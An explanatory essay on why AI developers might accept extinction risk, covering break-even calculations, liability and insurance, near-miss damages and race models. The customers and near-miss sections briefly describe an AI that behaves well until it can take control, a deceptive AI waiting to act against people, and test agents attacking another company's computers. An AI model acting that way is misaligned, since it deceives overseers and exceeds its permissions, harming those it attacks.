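A factory owner who poisons a river can avoid the harm by living upstream, but the people who run a developer could not escape an extinction they caused. Self-interest therefore gives them some reason for caution, even without a regulator. The puzzle is why leaders with no rivals to hurry them might still accept a risk that the planner would refuse.

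Suppose someone choosing between launching and never launching would gain G if the launch succeeded and lose L if it failed. They break even when the probability of failure is G/(G + L). To use invented numbers, if success is worth a tenth as much to the average person as the rest of their life, that person breaks even at 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. A founder who would gain five times as much and lose the same amount breaks even at about 33 percent.

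### Losses that never reach the accounts

The gap is wider if the developer considers only shareholder value. At $10 million a life, the figure Jones uses for Americans, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the value of a trillion-dollar company. A one-in-80,000 chance of extinction therefore does as much expected harm as the certain loss of the company. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a successful launch would raise its value from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, they could gain $4 trillion and lose only $1 trillion, so they would break even at an 80 percent risk of extinction.

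A company also leaves many benefits out of its accounts, since patients gain far more from a cure than its inventor can charge them. If it left out the same proportion of gains and losses, its break-even risk would match that of a planner who counts only people alive today. But its break-even risk is higher, because it can charge for at least some of the benefits and nobody could make it pay damages for extinction.

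No board would knowingly approve an 80 percent risk of extinction, because its members want to live. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, treat the company that cares only about profit as a worst case. They do not find it a plausible description of real companies, which consist of people who care what their products do, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. They note that a company does consider harm to itself and its customers, though it perhaps gives that harm too little weight.

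### Customers and investors

Customers usually pay less for a product they think is unsafe, and a company that sells one loses its reputation. Askell and colleagues point out that these pressures encourage safety only if buyers can tell how safe the product is. Few buyers can judge the safety of aviation software, and even an AI's makers struggle to explain its decisions. Buyers could wait to see what goes wrong, but waiting doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

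Better information would solve only part of the problem, because even well-informed customers would pay for too little safety. Extinction would kill billions of people who never bought the AI, just as a faulty car brake can kill a pedestrian. A customer who pays extra for a safer system therefore bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes files or ignores instructions, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more capable models also follow users' intentions better most of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do some safety work, but less reason to look for an AI that behaves well only until it can take control, because it would be an excellent product until then.

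Investors cannot protect themselves from extinction by selling their shares in AI companies, because extinction would make every investment worthless. By contrast, if a drug kills thousands of people, the maker's shares fall, and anyone who sold them early is better off. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of up to $2 trillion and OpenAI one of more than $1 trillion. Nolan notes that both would have to tell investors about their risks, perhaps including existential ones. Such a warning might deter investors who care about survival, but it would give the others no financial reason to prefer different shares.

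### Courts and insurers

Courts deter ordinary harm by making whoever causes it pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when the responsible party cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might also spend too little on its safety.

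If x is spending on care and p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, society does best when the developer minimises

x + p(x) × H,

where H is the harm. A developer with assets A, smaller than H, minimises x + p(x) × A instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an $8 billion safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society would save $50 billion in expected harm. A developer worth $1 trillion would save only $5 billion in expected liability, so it would skip the measure.

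The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any disaster it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts count the $8 billion measure as reasonable care, the developer will take it to avoid an expected liability of $10 billion. Shavell finds that negligence rules strengthen incentives in this way, but they require courts to know what reasonable care is. A developer that takes the measure also pays nothing for the 0.5 percent risk that remains, so it may launch a system that nobody should launch.

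Extinction leaves no courts, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards adds nothing to what the developer already stands to lose.

Insurance could in principle make a developer pay for risk in advance. But someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has little reason to insure against all of it, because 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never bear themselves. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful each customer is, and less careful if they cannot.

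Compulsory insurance also fails when the risk is extinction. At $10 million a life, a fair premium for a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people would be $80 billion. But no insurer could pay such a claim, and none would ever have to, because nobody would be left to file it. Competing insurers could therefore sell the cover for almost nothing, and so small a premium would not make developers more careful.

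Safety rules that apply before a launch do not depend on anyone surviving it. But regulators may understand the system even less well than its developer does, and Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can often move to another country. If progress is very fast, the rules may also come too late.

### Suing over near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to act before such a catastrophe happens. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts would award punitive damages, a sum beyond the actual harm, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another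 AI company. Under Weil's proposal, a court could consider both the harm to Hugging Face and what the attack revealed about the chance of something far worse.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind. The expected harm from extinction is $80 billion. To make the developer bear all of it, a court would have to award $800 billion after the smaller accident, because that accident would happen only one time in ten.

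That would nearly bankrupt a trillion-dollar company, even though the risk in this example is tiny. At a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction, the award would have to be $800 trillion, so the developer would again owe more than it could pay. Punitive damages therefore cannot make a developer bear the full cost of a risk anywhere near as large as the ones insiders discuss. They could still change its behaviour, since a 10 percent chance of losing the company is a strong reason to prevent the smaller accident.

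Punitive damages for an accident would reduce the risk of extinction only if the work done to prevent such accidents also reduced it. A developer might instead train its agents to avoid only the kinds of break-in that lead to lawsuits, or hide those that occur. Courts would have to base damages on how closely an accident was connected to the risk of extinction, and juries would have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree by a factor of ten or more. American law also limits punitive damages, so the proposal might need new legislation.

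Weil concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that near-miss damages have a more basic limit, which is that they have trouble with risks that are unlikely to produce warning accidents. A deceptive AI that waited until it could win before acting against people would be such a risk. Near-miss damages are therefore a poor response to deceptive systems, though they are promising for clumsy ones.

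### Money, fame and a longer life

The people in charge have only their own lives to lose, whatever the company's balance sheet, and for someone already rich, more money is probably not worth that risk. In Jones's utility function with γ = 2, a person who consumes 100 times the American average has a utility of 6.99, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. That person should refuse any risk of death above about one in 700. An employee who consumes the average amount, and whose shares might multiply that by ten, would go from 6 to 6.9 and should accept a risk of up to 13 percent.

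These results depend on the value of extra wealth falling quickly as a person gets richer. With log utility, the rich person would accept a 30 percent risk to become 100 times richer still. But log utility overstates most people's tolerance for risk, and very rich founders who keep working may care more about power or a place in history, which Jones's model doesn't include.

Longer life is the strongest selfish reason to launch, because money cannot yet buy it. A leader with about 40 years left would accept the same risk as Bostrom's planner, who considers only the interests of existing people. A leader's self-interest can therefore be fairly close to the common interest of people now alive, unless the leader is old or ill.

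Binder's formula for the highest acceptable risk, m/(m + s), shows more generally how a short horizon makes people reckless. A self-interested decision-maker replaces m, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, with the yearly chance of losing whatever they care about. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might set m close to 1 percent even in fairly peaceful times. If safety progress, s, is 10 percent a year, this raises the government's acceptable risk from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The last two rows of the table extend the idea to individuals, using the same rate of safety progress.

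| What the decision-maker fears during the wait | Yearly chance (m) | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human extinction from another cause | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| The country's destruction in a war | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Their own death, with 20 years left | 5% | 33% | 4 years |
| Losing their job before the launch | 10% | 50% | None |

The last row describes a chief executive who cares only about being in charge when the launch succeeds. Few people are that single-minded, but a milder version is easy to imagine. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who was about to help found OpenAI, told a conference that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, recounts the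 remark and notes that Altman did not appear to be joking. Right after the remark, Altman announced funding for AI safety research.

### When a safety technique makes things worse

Binder concludes that if someone publishes a technique that lowers the transition risk to between 1 and 9 percent, a selfish developer may launch when humanity would do better to wait.

Suppose launching today carries a 12 percent risk of extinction, and a new method due in five years will cut that risk to 2 percent. A government with an m of 1 percent has an 88 percent chance of surviving if it launches now and a 93 percent chance if it waits, so it waits. Then a researcher publishes a technique that cuts today's risk to 6 percent but does not improve the later method. The government now has a 94 percent chance of surviving if it launches immediately, so it does. Humanity's other dangers are smaller than the government's,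 and its total risk of extinction has risen from about 2.5 percent to 6 percent.

This depends on the developer having something better to wait for. If safety had improved steadily, the same government would have launched at 9 percent risk anyway, and a technique that cut the risk to 6 percent sooner would have made everyone safer. Binder's effect is therefore a weak reason to keep safety research secret in general. It matters most when a partial fix arrives shortly before a much better one.

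### Who ends up in charge

A developer that acted purely in humanity's interest could still launch too early if it underestimated the risk. Askell and colleagues warn that overconfident companies may invest too little in reducing risk. Developers are also more likely than others to be overconfident, because people who think the work is less dangerous are more likely to choose it.

Suppose ten equally well-informed people could lead a project whose true risk is 20 percent. Their estimates are spread evenly from 2 to 38 percent, so their average is correct. If only those who put the risk at 10 percent or less will take the job, three candidates remain, and their average estimate is 6 percent. The project gets an optimistic leader even though the group as a whole was unbiased. Tolerance for risk can have the same effect. Jones suggests in SIEPR's article that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing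 to gamble than the average person.

Departures can make a developer's staff even more optimistic, since those who worry most have the most reason to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams in 2026. However, people leave jobs for many reasons, and these exits alone are not evidence that optimists are replacing worried staff.

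### What insiders said about the risk

Optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because many insiders do not give low estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 percent.

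The clearest statements came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were determined to get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports, however, that he considers today's models low-risk. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

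Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held some in OpenAI. His case fits poorly with some readers' view that the warnings were marketing, meant to make Anthropic's product sound powerful just before it sold shares. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that pressure would make it do so later.

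David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson said this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes, and thought new rules would not be enough without that change. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already acknowledged that faster training and shorter release cycles made safety work harder to coordinate, Gizmodo reports.

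In its defense, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. In these replies, both companies described real precautions, but neither said what risk of extinction it would accept.

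The insiders' figures cover the risk from AI as a whole, over many years and whoever builds it, rather than the risk of a single launch, so someone who gives a figure of 10 percent has not necessarily agreed to run a 10 percent risk. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and shares but barely changes the chance of extinction. Fear of death may therefore give thousands of worried people almost no selfish reason to leave, even if they would all be safer if everyone did. Some insiders are worried about the danger but optimistic about a remedy. Nolan reports that both companies hope to use more powerful models to find ways to make later ones safe.

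### How far self-preservation goes

The people at the top can't use the employee's excuse, because their decisions can greatly change the risk. If they believed that a launch would probably kill them, almost none of the motives above would be enough to make them go ahead. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 OpenAI had held back its latest model over safety problems and stopped training its most advanced ones. This is only weak evidence that fear of extinction influenced the company, because lawsuits, bad publicity and the planned share sale also gave it reasons to stop.

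Bostrom's formula gives a rough estimate of how long a leader would delay if they wanted a very long life and would otherwise live another 40 years. With the same safety progress as in the table, the leader would wait nine years if the initial risk were 50 percent and about two and a half years if it were 25 percent. At 10 percent the leader would launch at once, whereas Binder's planner would wait another 23 years. Self-preservation is therefore a strong defence against a risk that leaders recognise as very large, but a weak one against risks of a few percent, which are also the easiest to underestimate.

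## How competition changes speed and safety

A leader can wait nine years for the risk to fall only if nobody else launches in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can launch now at a 20 percent risk of extinction or next year at a 10 percent risk. Life without the technology counts as 0, a successful launch as 100 and extinction as −100. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so the company waits.

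Now a rival appears with the same two options. Whoever launches first takes the whole prize if the launch succeeds, but everyone dies if it fails, including the other company's staff. If both try to launch at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what the original company can expect.

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company launches now | 20 | 60 |
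| Company waits | −20 | 35 |

Whatever the rival does, the company now does better by launching at once. The rival is in the same position, so both launch, and each has an expected value of 20 instead of the 35 it would have had if both had waited. The risk of extinction is 20 percent instead of 10. The company wants the prize and fears extinction as much as before, but if it waits, the rival may launch at the higher risk.

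### Trading safety for speed

Real developers have more than two options, because they can drop some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it is the first. Each team's score is its capability, which lies between 0 and a maximum, μ, minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level affects the probability of disaster.

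How far teams cut safety depends on their enmity, E, which measures how much they mind a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The company in the example has an enmity of 0.5 because it values a rival's success at 0, halfway between its own success (100) and extinction (−100).

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level, q, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Beating a rival, instead of losing to it, is worth q × E. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n similar teams. The gain and the cost balance when

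q = μ/(E × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for a race in which μ is 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

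| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it lets teams see when they would benefit from cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

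There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

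Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version. Suppose coming second in the example were worth 60 instead of 0, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.2. If the rival waited, the company could expect 62 from waiting and 60 from launching now, so it would wait too. It would still launch immediately if it thought the rival was about to launch. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, common aims or joint projects. They add that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder for teams to trust each other.

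### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

A developer's budget can also force it to choose between speed and safety, because researchers and computers used for one are not available for the other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between the two as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the first AGI arrives with less safety work done.

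Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose more rivals enter the example and every company moves staff from safety to speed, until the risk of extinction at launch reaches 55 percent. Winning is then worth 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10, so every company would prefer that nobody built the technology. But a company that lets a rival win can expect −55, because it faces the same risk of extinction with no chance of the prize. In an account of the research published by the authors' public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that companies will suffer any catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

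This could explain why some executives warn about extinction while spending billions on AI, and why they ask for regulation. If each company expects the race to leave it worse off, a rule that slowed all of them would benefit each one. However, executives who were optimistic about their own company's safety work would behave in much the same way, so the behaviour alone does not show that the industry has passed the critical number.

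Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only when the number of companies is below the critical number. Above that number, it raises the risk. This is probably because a company with good prospects wants to protect them, so it spends some of the extra resources on safety. When the race has become a losing one for every company, richer rivals mainly make the threat of losing more urgent. A limit on computing power could therefore slow a small industry down but make it less safe.

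### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would not hold back even if the possible disaster were extremely bad, because a company cannot escape the disaster by letting its rival go first.

In this model two developers are close to launching. The launch fails with probability p and costs each of them D, whoever launched. If it succeeds, it creates a prize of V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. The leader also pays the cost of launching, C. Their expected payoffs are

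leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − C

follower: (1 − p)SV − pD.

A developer launches first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, pD, so it cancels when they are compared. The advantage of leading is therefore (1 − p)(1 − 2S)V − C, regardless of the size of D.

The next table uses the company from the example, with a 20 percent risk, a prize of 100 that all goes to the leader, and a launch cost of 10.

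| Loss from extinction | Launch first | Let the rival launch | Advantage of launching first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

In the second and third rows, the company launches even though it would be much better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". The company wants to be first if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But launching is better than a world without the technology only if the prize exceeds 37.5 when the company's loss from extinction is 100, or 262.5 when that loss is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which the company launches at an expected loss.

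Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy does not strike either, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason the country has to wait rather than strike.

Fear of disaster can speed up the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a company estimates a 20 percent risk of extinction from its own launch and 25 percent from its rival's. If it counts extinction as a loss of 1,000, being first is worth an extra 50, because it believes it would prevent a more dangerous launch. The rival may also believe that its own launch would be safer. Tan concludes that a survivable accident might accelerate the race by increasing fear, unless it also led to rules that changed the developers' incentives.

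### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change those gains and losses. One is to make the leader alone pay for an unsafe launch. The payment would have to be 2D, twice each developer's loss from the disaster, to align the leader's decision with the two developers' joint interest. Since nobody could collect the money after extinction, the leader would have to deposit it before launching, and would forfeit it if it launched without an independent safety certificate.

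The 2D deposit assumes that the developer pays only if the launch fails. If the developer lost the deposit for any uncertified launch, successful or not, 2pD would deter it equally well, which is a fifth as much at a 20 percent risk of failure. Either sum would still be far too large for a company if D is the cost of extinction, as Tan accepts for the full 2D. Both sums cover only the losses to the two developers, and a planner who also counted the other eight billion people would demand much more.

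The second proposal is to share the prize. The follower's share has to reach

pD/(C + 2pD).

In the example, the required share is 40 percent if extinction costs each company 100, and about 49 percent if it costs 1,000. It never exceeds 50 percent, even if the calculation includes the losses of everyone on Earth, because a developer gains nothing by being first when the prize is split equally. This gives prize-sharing a great advantage over liability, since nobody has to estimate the cost of extinction or find the money to cover it.

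Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a similar result by adding prize-sharing to the race between teams. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This works like lower enmity, because the winner keeps less and everyone gets some satisfaction from the causes the donation supports. If the winner gives away half, and the teams regard a donation as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety level from 40 to 72 percent.

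They find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. The clause could take effect only if every competitor signed, so that developers couldn't benefit from the extra safety without making the promise.

A promise by the winner of the race to share its profits would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues note that a developer with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit against it. Power is also harder to share than money, so a government that fears permanent domination by its rival would not be much reassured by a promise of half the profits, particularly if the rival could later break it.

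### The contest and the hazard externality

Competing developers go too fast partly because they want to win and partly because they ignore harm to others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers start with an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so going slower usually means having better protection at each level of capability.

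In the main scenario, the three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 percent.

Gan explains the difference by the smallest safety gain that would make a developer accept a month's delay. Gan measures this gain as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, the required fall is 0.25 percent, the same as the developers' discount on profits that arrive a month later. The prize does not affect this decision, because a rule that delays everyone equally leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged.

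A racing developer gains more from saving a month because doing so also improves its odds of winning the prize. That improvement is worth another 2.5 percent, which brings the total to 2.75 percent. The extra danger from its speed threatens all three developers, but the developer counts only the third of the harm that falls on itself and ignores the rest, which is the hazard externality. It therefore accepts a delay only if the delay brings three times as much safety, or 8.25 percent.

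| Situation | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 6% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75% | 12% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 33% |
| Both | 8.25% | 75% |

The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so neither produces the full race alone, and the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent.

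Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology. The probability of catastrophe is then 25 percent under racing and 3.8 percent under the common rule. The contest's average share falls to 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes slightly more important.

### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

Gan assumes the 18 months, the 75 percent probability and the number of developers, taking all three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the importance of the prize at the level that makes them choose that share. Because the strength of the contest was chosen to fit the assumed speed, the model cannot be evidence that the contest is this strong.

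The 69-month result depends on those inputs and on an extreme policy. The common rule would cut the research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, almost a halt. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. The rule also serves only the developers' joint interests, so a planner might choose a different pace.

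The calculation also fails if the danger is low. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past the assumed speed, so none of that speed can be attributed to the contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below this threshold. Gan replies that those estimates cover many possible futures, and that the probability should be higher in a future where AI advances from one milestone to the next in 18 months. That is reasonable, but it means the results describe one dangerous scenario and are not a forecast.

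Two results are more useful as warnings about policy than as precise estimates. If every developer had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing developers would also put more into research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Gan therefore does not expect safety audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race. If only one developer slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent.

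### What would happen if everyone published everything

In Gan's model, three developers that immediately published every capability advance would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to, even though publishing research normally helps others go faster.

If every discovery reaches all three developers immediately, none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a developer's chance of winning. Publication also removes the hazard externality. A developer that works in private gets the whole benefit of its own earlier finish. If it publishes, its work is only a third of the joint effort, so it brings the shared finish forward by a third as much. Its contribution to the shared danger is also a third. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the developer weighs them as the common rule would.

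In the two-company example, if both companies published everything, they would always be ready to launch the same system on the same terms. If neither could get ahead by launching early, both would wait, because a joint launch is worth 20 to each company now and 35 next year.

Gan lists several ways in which real publication would fall short. The discoverer would have a head start if it delayed publication by a few months or withheld any research. Foreign rivals could read the results without publishing their own. The model also covers only catastrophes in which developers lose control, not deliberate harm by people using published methods. The result is therefore a weak argument for releasing dangerous systems to the public, but a better one for sharing advances among all the leading developers, if they could check that nobody was withholding anything.

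This does not contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model learn how far ahead or behind they are but cannot use each other's work to catch up.

### Where the models disagree

All four models combine a private prize with a shared disaster, and in all of them rivals can take risks that they would avoid if they decided together. None uses the behaviour of real AI companies to estimate how strong this effect is. Competition might sometimes make companies more cautious instead, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that they may delay a launch to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting makes sense only if people would survive the rival's failures.

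Whether more rivals make development more dangerous depends on the model. Adding developers usually increases the danger in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan, but Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger is greatest with two rivals. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. Developers have less reason to loosen them further when there are many competitors, because doing so is less likely to win the prize, while a catastrophe would be just as deadly to them.

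Polborn's formula gives a risk of 42 percent with two developers, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten, if the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe and the contest strongly favours the most powerful system. The model assumes that extra developers add no danger themselves. If each ran a separate project that could go wrong independently, the risk might instead rise with the number of developers.

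Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a greater danger deters racing. Tan finds that the size of the disaster makes no difference. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a worse disaster should make teams more careful, because losing to a rival looks less bad by comparison. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 for the company in the example, its enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. A higher probability of disaster can also deter racing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers that copy whichever strategies do well. When cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development takes over at moderate risks, but safe development replaces it once the risk of a disaster exceeds 78 percent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough hazard rules out permanent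 racing between two companies that can watch and respond to each other.

The example shows which assumption is responsible. Here are the company's prospects again, without the launch cost, if extinction counts as −1,000.

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company launches now | −160 | −120 |
| Company waits | −200 | −55 |

If the rival is going to launch now, the company still does better by launching too, because the risk of extinction is 20 percent whatever it does and only the prize can affect its choice. This is Tan's case. If the rival is going to wait, the company would rather wait as well, because launching now would raise the risk from 10 to 20 percent. When extinction counted as −100, the company would have launched in both cases. It prefers to wait if its rival waits only once the loss from extinction exceeds 350. If the rival would never launch, the company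 would not launch either, since even launching next year would be worth −10.

A larger disaster therefore deters a developer only if its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. Tan rules this out by assuming that the rival is about to launch at the same risk. In the other models, a developer's choices affect the total danger, either directly or through its rivals' responses. Tan recognises the difference when discussing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers can cooperate if the expected harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan describes developers already racing.

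Developers that are years from launching and can see what their rivals are doing have more reason to hold back than a developer whose rival could launch tomorrow. But each developer acts on what it believes about the others. If it wrongly believes that a rival will not stop, it will ignore the shared danger just as it would if the belief were true.

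## Whether fewer developers, or only one, would be safer

Merging all the developers into one would end the race between them. It would also prevent one developer from launching while others think it is too dangerous. Even if several developers want only what is best for humanity and do not mind who launches, they will disagree about how great the risk is, and the launch will happen as soon as one of them thinks the risk is worth taking.

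### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If a launch would do more harm than good, and each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With p at 5 percent, this comes to 5 percent for one developer, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty.

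The most optimistic developer in this example decides, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. This happens even if no developer is selfish or biased, and even though the average estimate becomes more reliable as more developers join. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

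In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one importer was enough. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is strongest when the harm is hard to judge. In the model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the launch plus a random error. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), each developer has a 16 percent chance of thinking the launch is good, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead is 58 percent. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that any of the five goes ahead is below 1 percent. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ so much that some must be badly wrong.

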